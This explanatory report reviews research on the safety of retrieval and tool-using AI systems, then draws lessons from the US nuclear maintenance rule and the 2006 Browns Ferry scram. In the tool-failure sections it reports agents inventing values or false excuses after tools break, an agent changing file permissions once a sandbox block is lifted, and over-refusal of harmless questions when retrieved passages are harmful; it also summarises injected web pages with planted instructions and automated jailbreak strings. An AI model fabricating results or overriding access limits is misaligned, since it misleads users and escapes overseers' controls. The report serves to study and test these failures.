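A company that already uses retrieval needs to know what happens when it degrades more than what happens when it is switched on. Yu and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this. They gave a small Llama model two versions of the same Wikipedia search, each with the same number of steps and results. On a fact-checking test, the weaker version placed 16.8% of the needed documents in its top five results, and the better version placed 49.7%. The model was often slightly safer with the better search than with the weaker one, but never as safe as without search.

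This suggests that search quality matters less for refusals than having a search at all. But the experiment used a single small model, and the researchers measured search quality on fact-checking claims, not on the harmful requests. Both versions also worked as designed, unlike the broken index that Paul and Nandy describe, which returned irrelevant text.

The conditions with random or unrelated documents are the closest to a broken index, and in them models refused as often as they did without documents, or more often. A broken index could therefore make the system look safer. If the pharmacy's index began returning articles about gardening, the assistant would find nothing relevant and turn away more people asking about lethal doses, and a chart of refusals would appear to show an improvement. Meanwhile, the customer on warfarin would no longer get her warning. Engineers should count refusals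 for lack of information separately, since a sudden rise in them is a sign that retrieval has failed.

Bad documents can, however, lead to unsafe results when they are relevant and look credible. In *SafeSearch* (not the paper of the same title by Zhan and colleagues), Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked harmless questions and added one unreliable page to real search results. They tested 17 models on 300 cases covering misinformation, hidden advertising, bias, harmful advice and planted instructions. In the simplest design, which searched once using the user's exact words, GPT-4.1-mini produced the unsafe result in 90.5% of trials. Agents built on GPT-5 were safer and more helpful.

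Dong and colleagues kept only cases in which the bad page had misled a trial agent that answered safely without it, so the 90.5% doesn't estimate how often search agents go wrong in ordinary use. The cases show that worse search results can cause harm, and they are useful for comparing models. The paper measured the frequency of bad pages separately and found that 380 of 8,933 highly ranked results, or 4.3%, came from content farms and similar sites.

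### Whether retrieval can make answers safer

Retrieval helps models answer correctly when it returns the right document. The five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* answered 4% to 10% of harmless questions correctly from memory, and 82% to 92% when they had a document with the answer. The leaflet on ibuprofen and warfarin would probably also lead to more answers that include the warning.

None of these studies measured that directly. The opposing pages in Nawal and colleagues' experiment contained warnings, but the requests were harmful, so the experiment tested whether the model would refuse. The pharmacy's customer has asked an innocent question and needs the model to pass the warning on. A page with a warning could fail to stop the model from helping someone write a bomb threat and still protect the customer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out medical advice because whether it is harmful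 depends so much on the situation.

Dong and colleagues asked an agent 1,000 innocent health questions, concentrating on obscure ones without settled answers. Switching on web search changed the answer from yes to no, or the reverse, in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment. The sources included personal anecdotes and other weak pages, so the result is weak evidence about a pharmacy that searches only its own leaflets. Yu and colleagues found no significant change in the safety of answers to 250 harmless prompts when they added web search, but they were not testing for missing warnings.

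Retrieval can also make a model too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines how models refuse harmless questions when some retrieved passages are harmful. If the pharmacy's index returned a passage on deliberate overdoses alongside the leaflet, the assistant might refuse to discuss ibuprofen at all, and the customer would again not get her warning.

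A researcher could easily run the missing experiment by writing harmless questions that each need a particular warning, then comparing how often the model gives the warning when it has the right leaflet, an outdated one, an irrelevant one or none. For a medical assistant, this would be more informative than another test with questions about bombs.

### When the judges disagree

All these results depend on automated judges, which often disagree. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured agreement between their judges using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Llama Guard and WildGuard scored 0.66 with each other, while ShieldGemma scored 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two.

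The three judges flagged similar shares of answers overall (Llama Guard 14.1%, ShieldGemma 16.9% and WildGuard 19.6%), but they differed in particular categories. On fraud, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%, while ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud apparently doesn't fit any of these well. A majority vote only partly solves this. Because ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, the other two judges must both flag a fraud answer for it to count as unsafe, so a fraud answer needs stronger evidence than one about explosives.

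The comparisons within each study are more reliable than the percentages. The judges in *RAG-Safety-Bench* produced broadly the same pattern across models and conditions, so using a different judge would probably not reverse its main findings. But comparing An and colleagues' 9.2% with a rate from another study is a poor way to judge which model is safer.

A judge could still distort a comparison if its mistakes depend on whether the model used retrieval. A long answer that quotes an encyclopedia is harder to classify than a short refusal, and a judge may flag it because of its subject or pass it because it sounds educational. Nawal and colleagues had two people rescore 400 responses and found that GPT-4o agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.74) and did not tend to be harsher or milder. A company that runs its own tests should do the same, with separate samples of answers written with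 and without documents.

### What a document filter misses

A natural safeguard is to check every document before the model reads it. In An and colleagues' experiment, even a perfect filter could have prevented at most 18% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers, because the rest followed documents that were safe. A filter would prevent more on the open web, where more pages are dangerous. *RAG-Safety-Bench* also shows that keeping the answer out of the model's input is worthwhile.

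Real filters make many mistakes. When Nawal and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 check each page on its own, it flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly helped with a harmful act and 18.8% of those that opposed it. Such a filter would let through most of the pages that help with harmful acts and remove almost a fifth of those that oppose them.

Checking the request together with the page worked better, stopping 86.1% of harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. However, when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the same page, the filter stopped only 35.0%, so it was mostly reacting to the request. Filtering the finished answer removed most of the harm but wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of safe answers. That rate might be lower on ordinary questions, but a pharmacy would have to measure it before relying on such a filter.

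Engineers therefore need to test the whole path, from the request through the search to the final answer. They can send harmful requests and compare the answers with those the model gives alone. They should repeat the test when the index, the number of documents, the model or the instructions about searching change. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini searched the web for 634 of 1,000 prompts under its own instructions and for 478 under those of another OpenAI model. Such a change alters how many requests reach the model with documents attached, even if the search tool and the model stay the same.

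Tests of the model alone can also raise false alarms. An and colleagues used automated methods to find text strings that made Llama-3-8B comply with harmful questions, and most of these stopped working once retrieval was on. An engineer who tested only the model would have spent time on these attacks and missed the ordinary harmful questions that the deployed system answers.

The size of the problem in today's best systems is uncertain, because most of the models in these experiments are small and the newest date from about 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the better closed models changed little, so current ones may change even less. Outsiders will find this hard to check because they risk being banned under the companies' terms of service, which is why Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not run their questions on commercial models. The companies can run the tests without that risk, and the questions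 and documents are free to download.

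## Experiments on failing tools

Retrieval usually adds text to what a model already knows, but a tool often supplies the one fact that an answer depends on. If the tool breaks, the model may be left with no information or false information. Researchers study this with fault injection, which means breaking a tool on purpose and recording what the agent does next. Most of these experiments measure whether the agent still finishes its task, and only a few measure whether it tells the user honestly about the failure.

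### Six faults in a crisis-line lookup

Suppose a chat assistant serves people in many countries. When a user writes about suicide, the assistant calls a directory with the user's country and passes on the number of a local crisis line. This is a safety-relevant function, and the assistant has fulfilled it only if someone who can help answers the phone. Late one evening, a user in Dublin writes that she wants to die. The lookup could fail in six ways:

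| Fault | What happens in the lookup | What an uptime monitor records |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | The directory doesn't answer within the time limit | Timeout |
| Explicit error | The directory returns an error message | Error |
| Malformed call | The model writes the country in the wrong format | Error, or nothing if the call never arrives |
| Partial result | The directory returns two of its five Irish entries | Success |
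| Stale result | The directory returns a number that a charity gave up last month | Success |
| Plausible wrong result | The directory returns the number of a service in another country | Success |

After a timeout or an error, the assistant can admit that it couldn't find a local line and suggest the emergency services, or it can invent a number or recall an old one. When the model sends a malformed tool call, it can often correct the request if the directory returns an error message describing the mistake. If the software between the model and the directory discards the call without an error message, the user may get a sympathetic reply with no number in it.

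The other three faults tend to produce a confident answer. The two entries in the partial result might both be closed at night, while one of the missing three is always open. The stale number no longer works. Someone may answer the foreign number but be unable to send help to Dublin. In each case, the user may not try again.

Uptime monitoring tracks how many requests get a reply, how long replies take and how many carry error codes. The last three faults change none of these. Even an outage can be recorded as successful replies. In *The Benchmark Gap*, Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, describes launching Kimi K2.5 with a misconfigured gateway. Under heavy load, the gateway returned a success code with an empty body, so customers' programs did not retry.

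A plausible wrong result is also the hardest fault for the model to detect. A partial list may end abruptly and an old record may carry a date, but a wrong phone number looks like any other. The assistant called the directory because it could not reliably produce the number itself, so it has little to compare the result with. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the correct value in time, too late, or never. An assistant with only one directory will probably never get the correct value, so better reasoning would hardly help.

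The directory itself may be working correctly. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, examines the whole chain from the agent through the connecting software to the tool. If the connecting software drops the country from the request, the directory will return a correct answer to the altered request, and a test of the directory alone will pass.

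### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on tools that return wrong results without an error message. They gave 300 arithmetic problems, together with a calculator's output, to five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. In the broken condition, they changed a digit of the output, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. If the correct answer was 25, the model might see 21, 205 or −25.

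The models tended to copy the calculator's wrong answer, sometimes with an invented justification. Accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the best result without a calculator. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 avoided the sharp drop, and only when the sign was flipped, an error that is easy to spot without redoing the calculation.

A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of the models. With step-by-step reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. These models are now old, and the task was unusually favorable because they could work out the answer themselves, which is impossible for facts like a crisis line's phone number.

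### Errors that agents flag and values they accept

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested agents on longer tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. The six models were a reasoning and an ordinary version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Some of the 1,920 trials had no fault. In the rest, Kraishan injected a timeout, removed a tool, renamed a parameter so that calls failed, or altered a returned value but kept its format. These alterations were fairly large, such as changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

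Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with an altered value. The second figure overstates how well they detected altered values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free trials.

The reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action more often. The two groups recovered about equally well. Three pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning makes agents worse at flagging faults, but a company shouldn't assume that it makes them better.

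Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every result, but their detection rate for altered values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan suggests that such an instruction becomes less effective in the middle of a task. The warning about the calculator may also have worked better because the models could redo the sum.

An agent counted as recovered if its task ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline. Removing a tool lowered the rate to 39.9%, while altering a value lowered it only to 60.4%. The second figure can understate the harm from altered values, because the measure covers records such as bookings and files but not what the agent told the user. An assistant that passed on the wrong crisis number would change no record and could count as fully recovered.

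### Invented answers

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) scored agents' final answers. They built 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A judge model compared the answers from 2,100 runs with the known truth. It labelled answers fabricated if they asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and honest failures if they reported the problem or gave no result.

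The agents fabricated answers in 17.3% of runs, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The type of fault explained more of the variation than the model did. These are the results for some of the faults:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
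| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one partial result, the tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates how often agents accept such data, because agents received damaged data in only 223 of the 324 runs with this fault. The fault was never triggered in 17 runs and had nothing to change in another 84.

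Kaynar and colleagues then changed only the content of the tool's reply. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. A tool that cannot provide complete data should therefore return an explicit message that data is missing, though some agents will still invent an answer.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found a sharper difference in a simpler test, reported in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for records from fictional company systems, such as an account balance or a patient's blood result. They forced the model to call a tool and made every reply from the tool unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's reply could not support or blamed a restriction that did not exist.

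On the 688 questions that the tools were meant to answer, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool's reply carried an error status. When the status was "ok", the rate depended on what was wrong with the data, reaching 45.3% when a redaction mark replaced the values. Some of those answers may have only repeated the mark, which would mislead few users. The 18.6% rate for stale or expired data is more worrying, because an old value can look usable. False excuses of the kind Singh found were rare here, at no more than 1.74% in any condition.

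The two studies seem to disagree about incomplete data because they tested different kinds. Gemini gave dishonest answers to only 3.5% of truncated replies, but those replies broke off before the requested value, so the gap was obvious. Kaynar and colleagues' agents often received a shorter list that looked complete. The zero rate after explicit errors doesn't hold for every model. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment with different replies, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in none of its runs after a plain denial, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 33%.

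Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard instructions of nine agent frameworks, the ready-made software for building agents, and found that none covered what the model should do when a tool fails. When they instructed the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. The crisis assistant's harness could look for "FAILED" and add a stored emergency number to the reply. However, every tool call in the benchmark failed, so the test could not measure how often a model would write "FAILED" after a good result. The instruction also does not help when a tool returns a wrong number that looks right.

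### Retries, checks and workarounds

Retrying works well for temporary outages. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, injected 12 types of fault into five agents. For the weakest agent, retries raised the success rate after timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. With stale data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever remedy the researchers tried. Retrying a request to the crisis directory would also return the same dead number.

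Using a larger model may not help much when tools fail. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools. Under mostly permanent faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score. The results varied with the harness, the software that ran the agent, so improving its error handling may be more useful. Training models on tool errors can also help. Kraishan cites a 2025 study, PALADIN, in which such training raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%.

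Another remedy is to check the answer. Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model supervise the agent, while code checked whether the values in the answer appeared in the tools' output. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when tools returned partial results, because an answer calculated from damaged data still matches that data. The same check would approve a wrong crisis number if the directory returned it.

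Checking each tool result before it reaches the model has similar limits. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested a detector on faults taken from real production incidents. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 faults hidden in plausible text. A rule requiring an Irish number to have the right length and prefix would catch the foreign number, but not a charity's old number.

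Some successful recoveries may be unsafe. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, one fault made a file unreadable, and the test environment normally stopped agents from changing its permissions. When the researchers lifted this block, the share of affected tasks that DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Repairing the file was reasonable because this was a fault in a sandbox, but in a hospital the same restriction might protect a patient's records, and an agent that changed the permissions would gain unauthorized access. Scoring only the final answer would count both cases as successes.

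### The same model on different hosts

A company can also weaken tool use by running a good model badly. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models so that other companies can host them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) explains that performance varied from host to host and that customers had no easy way to check it, so Moonshot AI released a test called the K2 Vendor Verifier.

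According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documentation, the verifier sends the host a fixed set of conversations with tool descriptions and compares the responses with those from Moonshot AI's own service. One main measure is how closely the hosted model matches the official service in when it calls a tool. Precision (P) is the share of the host's calls made where the official service also called a tool. Recall (R) is the share of the official service's calls made where the host also called one. The verifier combines them into an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. The other main measure, schema accuracy, is the share of calls in a valid format.

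vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's use of the verifier to test vLLM, an open-source program for running models. On 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 tool calls through Moonshot AI's service, all valid, and 248 through vLLM, of which 218 were valid. The main cause was a missing marker that opens the assistant's turn. A security rule had led vLLM to drop the setting that adds this marker, and without the marker the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of starting a reply. In some other cases, vLLM discarded usable calls because their identifiers had an unexpected format.

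After repairs, the model made 1,325 tool calls, of which 1,007 were valid according to the published table, a schema accuracy of 76.00%. Precision was 81.96%, recall was 85.24% and the F1 score was 83.57%. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot AI's service prevents by restricting what the model can write. Because 99.925% of requests completed successfully, an uptime monitor would have shown almost perfect service even though nearly a quarter of the tool calls were invalid.

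If the crisis assistant ran on this repaired system and the same recall applied, it would skip about 15 of every 100 lookups that the official service would make. The real rate could be quite different, because the test requests were not messages from people in distress. Some disagreement is also normal between two runs of the same model. For example, Moonshot AI's standard and Turbo services made 1,286 and 1,301 calls on the same test. Schema accuracy does not measure whether a call is sensible, so a correctly formatted request for French crisis lines would pass even if the user was in Dublin.

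The verifier has since grown. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, lists six checks for settings, reading text in images, other visual input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The official service scored 91.0 on the text-reading test, 78.8 on the visual test and 98.4 on the mathematics test, which gives hosts a target. Fireworks, a host, says it matched the official service on the verifier's tests for the earlier K2.5, but this result is self-reported.

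A single pass is not enough, because *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that the quality of the same model differs between hosts and drifts over time. A full run of the verifier takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so daily runs would be expensive. A host could repeat the tool-call part more often. None of the six checks measures whether the hosted model still refuses dangerous requests or gives needed warnings.

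### Task success and safety

Most of these results measure whether the agent finished its task or called its tools correctly. Kaynar et al. and Sethi et al. come closest to measuring safety, because they score whether the agent misled the user. But an agent can be honest and still be unsafe. Kaynar et al.'s "honest failure" category includes runs that ended with no answer, which is acceptable when a user asks about revenue but dangerous when a user has just written that she wants to die.

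Task scores can also fail to show the harm. In the tests based on real incidents in *Outcome Monitors*, corrupted values spread to later steps in about one in five of the episodes where the researchers could track them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed.

To test the crisis lookup directly, a researcher would use realistic messages from people in distress in several countries and break the directory in each of the six ways. The researcher would record whether the reply contained a number that works from the user's country and is open at that hour and, if it did not, whether the assistant admitted the failure and offered another way to get help. A wrong number should score worse than an honest admission, because the user might try to call only once.

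Today's strongest models would probably do better than the mostly small or older ones in these experiments. The improvement would probably be smallest when the directory gives a plausible wrong number and the assistant has no second source. Someone has to check the directory itself, if necessary by ringing the numbers.

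## The US nuclear maintenance rule

In the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) grew concerned that many disturbances and shutdowns at nuclear plants began in ordinary industrial equipment that its regulations mostly did not cover, such as the pumps and controls on the side of the plant that makes electricity. *Maintenance Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned* (Callan, 1997), a staff report to the NRC's commissioners, describes how this concern led to a new regulation. The NRC already required plant owners to find and fix safety problems promptly, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, the trends showed that this requirement alone was not controlling the risk.

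The NRC published the new regulation, 10 CFR 50.65, usually called the maintenance rule, in July 1991 and gave plants until July 1996 to comply. Plants must monitor their safety-classified components, which the nuclear industry calls "safety-related", and some equipment without that label. The NRC therefore had to decide which unlabelled equipment the rule should cover, and AI companies face the same decision about auxiliary components.

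Monitoring a part under the rule does not make it safety equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018), a draft revision of its Regulatory Guide 1.160, explains that such parts can stay at normal industrial quality. Their owners don't have to produce the design and construction paperwork that a safety system needs.

### Which equipment the rule covers

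Equipment that isn't safety-related comes under the rule if it meets any of three tests. Most of these examples come from NUMARC 93-01, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), which the industry wrote to explain how to comply:

| Test | What brings equipment under the rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency use | Operators rely on it to limit an accident or disturbance, or use it in emergency procedures | A tank that supplies water to backup pumps; emergency lighting |
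| Prevention | Its failure could stop safety-related equipment from doing its job | A heating pipe above a safety-related electrical panel |
| Shutdown | Its failure could cause a scram (a rapid reactor shutdown) or set off a safety-related system | The turbine; a radiation monitor that can close off the control room's ventilation |

The emergency-use test is close to a test of purpose, since it depends on what the plant's operators plan to do with the equipment. It also covers equipment they need that isn't listed in their procedures. For example, a procedure may include opening a valve but not list the lights and radios needed to find it and report back.

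The prevention and shutdown tests are based on what could happen if a piece of equipment fails. A heating pipe has no safety function, but if it leaks onto the wrong panel, it can disable equipment that protects the reactor. The shutdown test also covers faults that trigger safety systems when they aren't needed. A scram, or rapid shutdown, is a protective action, but the NRC wants few of them because the safety systems could fail each time.

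The emergency-use test does not cover every piece of equipment named in an emergency procedure. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American plants developed strategies for using additional equipment in disasters worse than those the plants were designed for. Under the NRC's draft, this equipment does not come under the rule just because an emergency procedure refers operators to it as an extra layer of defence, but it does if the plant relies on it to handle the accidents the plant was designed for.

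The rule covers all equipment that meets one of its tests, even if the equipment's estimated risk is low. Operators consider risk only afterwards, when they decide how closely to monitor each item. This makes the scope wide, but it also means that a mistake in a risk calculation can't exclude equipment.

### Failures that nobody has seen

NUMARC 93-01 limits how far operators have to look when they apply the prevention and shutdown tests, because the word "could" in those tests might otherwise seem to cover everything in the plant. Operators use their own plant's history, the experience of the rest of the industry and the engineering analyses they already have. They don't have to work out hypothetical failures that might arise from connections between systems but have never happened.

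Under the shutdown test, a part is covered if its failure has caused a scram or set off a safety system at the same site or at a plant with a similar design. It is also covered if the plant's existing safety analysis shows that its failure would do so. If the failure has had these effects only at other sites, or only in an analysis, the operator can exclude the part by showing that spare equipment makes a scram implausible. Both analysis and operating experience have to support that claim.

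The guideline is therefore narrower than the rule's wording. The rule covers equipment whose failure *could* cause a scram, while the guideline mainly has operators check whether a failure *has* caused one. The NRC accepted this approach. It is more practical than trying to imagine every possible chain of faults, because an engineer can finish searching a set of records and an inspector can repeat the search.

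The disadvantage is that a new kind of failure can come from a part that nobody was monitoring. Plants could also have missed older kinds of failure. When they first applied the rule, the guideline called for a review of industry experience from the previous two refuelling cycles or 36 months, which could have left out a fault that last occurred in 1990 unless an analysis covered it.

Operators also overlooked failures they had already experienced. In the first 18 inspections after the rule took effect, NRC staff found a plant that had left out its cooling towers, although their failure had caused one scram and nearly caused another. Other omissions included communications and emergency lighting. Callan considered most of these omissions relatively minor.

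### Functions and performance criteria

Once operators have decided that the rule covers an item, they record the function that brought it under the rule. For example, the blowdown valves on a steam generator help to keep the water chemistry right when they are open, which is not a safety function. Their safety function is to close when the steam generator has to be isolated, so a valve has failed in that function if it sticks open, whereas sticking shut is only a nuisance. If operators recorded only "blowdown valve", they would have to argue about which failures counted.

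The operators then sort the equipment into high and low safety significance. A panel of people who know the plant usually makes this decision using a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of faults would damage the reactor core. If F is the estimated frequency of core damage per year, the panel looks at two ratios for each component:

- Risk achievement worth is F with the component always failed, divided by F. A value of 2 or more suggests high significance.
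- Risk reduction worth is F divided by F with the component perfectly reliable. A value above 1.005 suggests high significance.

A component can score high on one ratio and low on another. Suppose F is 10 in a million per year. If a backup pump were always failed, F would rise to 30 in a million, and if the pump never failed, F would fall to 9.98 in a million. The pump's risk achievement worth is then 3, and its risk reduction worth is about 1.002. The pump is already so reliable that improving it would hardly help, but losing it would triple the risk. A panel that looked only at risk reduction would probably give this pump too little attention.

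The panel also considers which components appear in the combinations of faults that together account for about 90% of the risk. It doesn't have to follow any of the three measures mechanically, because each depends on the assumptions in the model.

The significance of the equipment, and whether it normally runs, determine the minimum monitoring:

| Equipment | What operators monitor |
|---|---|
| High safety significance | Its own reliability and availability |
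| Low significance, on standby | Its own reliability |
| Low significance, normally running | Usually plant-wide figures, such as unplanned scrams |

Standby equipment needs its own measurements because its failure can go unnoticed for months, until the next test or the next time the plant needs it. Some operators wrongly treated anything with its power on as normally running. The NRC's draft corrects this by defining normally running equipment as equipment whose failure would be readily apparent.

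Plant-wide figures can also miss failures in equipment that runs all the time. At one plant, the rule covered the system that shows the position of the control rods and the system that cools the spent fuel pool. A failure in either would not have affected the guideline's three plant-wide figures, which are the number of scrams, the number of safety system activations and the amount of lost electricity production, so the operator had to add other criteria.

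Operators choose the limits but have to justify them, which many of the plants in the early inspections had failed to do. Some allowed every item the same number of failures per refuelling cycle, regardless of how often the plant used it. Two failures in 200 starts is a 99% success rate, but two in 20 is only 90%. For comparison, plants had committed to 95% or 97.5% reliability for their emergency diesel generators.

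### After a failure

When equipment fails, the operator has to find out whether the equipment lost the function that brought it under the rule and whether proper maintenance should have prevented the loss. If both are true, the event is a "maintenance preventable functional failure". Equipment that still runs can count as failed if it is out of adjustment. A first failure caused by a design or manufacturing fault does not count, and neither does one that the operator had decided to allow, such as the failure of a cheap part that contributes almost nothing to safety.

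An example in NUMARC 93-01 shows that whether an operator must investigate a failure can depend on the recorded function. Plant A has two condenser cooling pumps and needs both, while Plant B has three and needs two. If Plant A loses a pump, the reactor scrams (shuts down rapidly) and the operator has to investigate. Plant B keeps running after losing a pump, and the rule doesn't require its operator to investigate, even if a second failure of the same type occurs several weeks later.

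This saves work, but Plant B can lose its spare without any response under the rule, even though whatever broke the first pump might break the others. The guideline is stricter about standby systems and those with high safety significance. Where these have duplicate sets of equipment and need improvement goals, each set should have its own goals, so that one set's good performance doesn't obscure another's poor performance.

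Under paragraph (a)(1) of the rule, operators set goals for their equipment, monitor it against them and correct any shortfall. Under paragraph (a)(2), they can skip this for equipment that preventive maintenance already keeps in good condition. The guideline makes this exception the default by starting all equipment under (a)(2), where operators still check it against its performance criteria. If equipment misses a criterion, or if the same preventable failure happens again after a repair, the operator considers moving it to (a)(1) and setting a goal that addresses the cause.

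Equipment can return to (a)(2) after it has performed acceptably in three consecutive test periods of up to six months each, or two longer ones. A documented technical assessment that the cause is known and corrected is also enough. This option is reasonable for a pump whose cracked part has been replaced, but it depends heavily on a correct diagnosis.

When operators asked, the NRC said it would not treat a long (a)(1) list as a sign of poor maintenance. Two identical plants can have lists of different lengths because one counts three sets of pumps as one system and the other counts them as three, or because one sets stricter limits. The NRC also warned managers against judging their staff by the length of the list, since this might discourage people from adding equipment that needed attention.

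That worry was justified. Callan reported that some operators seemed reluctant to label failures as preventable, even though a preventable failure did not violate the rule. Some then did violate it by failing to monitor equipment properly.

Paragraph (a)(3) requires operators to review the whole programme at least once per refuelling cycle, and at least every 24 months. They have to balance reliability against availability, because testing and servicing a machine can take it out of use. A generator that starts every time but spends two months a year in maintenance may be less useful than one that occasionally fails to start. Paragraph (a)(4), which the NRC added in 1999, requires operators to assess and manage the added risk from maintenance before they begin the work.

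### Browns Ferry, August 2006

An event at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama shows the uses and limits of the three tests. On 19 August 2006, both of Unit 3's recirculation pumps, which drive water through the reactor core, stopped. The flow was then too low for the reactor's power level, which can make a reactor unstable. The operators scrammed the reactor (shut it down rapidly) by hand, as their procedures required.

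The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (Information Notice 2007-15, 2007) traces the event to a computer network. The electronic controllers that drove the pumps had stopped responding, and so had a controller on the same network for equipment that cleans the plant's water. None of these devices was safety-related.

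On a basic network of this kind, each device has to read every broadcast message, including messages meant for others. Too many messages can slow a device down or freeze it. Staff at Browns Ferry later tested the pump controllers and found that they failed at traffic levels the plant's 10-megabit network could carry.

Nobody established where the traffic came from. The water controller might have malfunctioned and flooded the network, or traffic from another source might have frozen all the devices. Information from the water controller's manufacturer made the second explanation more likely. In a letter to two members of Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) confirmed that the source was still unknown, but ruled out a cyber attack because the network had no connection outside the plant. The reactor had been at 40% power, and all its safety-related systems had worked as designed.

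The event does not show whether the pumps, controllers or network met the emergency-use test, because that depends on Browns Ferry's accident analysis and emergency procedures. It also gives no reason to include this equipment under the prevention test, since the safety systems kept working. NRC regulations separately require safety systems to withstand credible failures in other systems, which is an alternative to monitoring those other systems.

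The pumps and their controllers clearly meet the shutdown test. The network also meets it, because overloading it disabled the controllers, but this is much easier to see after the event than before. Under NUMARC 93-01, staff at Browns Ferry did not have to consider a flood of messages that would stop both pumps unless one had already happened at a nuclear plant or an existing analysis described it. Similar network failures were on record in other industries, but a search of nuclear operating experience might not have found them. The water controller meets the test if it caused the flood of messages, but nobody knows whether it did.

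Even if the network had been under the rule, monitoring might not have helped. If Browns Ferry had classed the network as normally running equipment of low significance, the plant could have relied on counting unplanned scrams, and the first warning would have been the scram itself. Automatic scrams are another possible criterion in the guideline, but a plant that counted only those would have missed this one, because the operators shut the reactor down by hand. A better criterion would have been the amount of network traffic, with a limit well below the level at which the controllers froze.

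The failure might not have counted as preventable by maintenance either, because connecting controllers to a network that can overwhelm them looks like a design fault, and a first failure of that kind is exempt. The plant's owner still disconnected the pump controllers from the network before restarting Unit 3, did the same at Unit 2, and developed firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach vulnerable devices.

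The information notice described the event to other plants but did not require them to act. NUMARC 93-01 has a stronger effect, at least on plants that follow it, because a scram at one plant can bring the same equipment under the rule at plants with a similar design. When the members of Congress asked whether the NRC would use its authority under the maintenance rule to investigate, the NRC said yes, but it mostly described its routine inspection of the operator's corrective actions.

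### Safety labels and actual importance

Two other NRC regulations also separate a part's label from its importance. Section 50.69, which plants can choose to adopt, sorts equipment into four risk-informed safety classes (RISC):

| | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

RISC-2 contains equipment that matters to safety but isn't officially classed as a safety system, and operators must ensure that it performs as well as the risk assessment assumes. RISC-3 contains equipment that has a safety label but contributes little to safety, and operators can relax many of the special requirements for it. They can also stop monitoring RISC-3 and RISC-4 equipment under the maintenance rule, although they still have to assess risk before maintenance.

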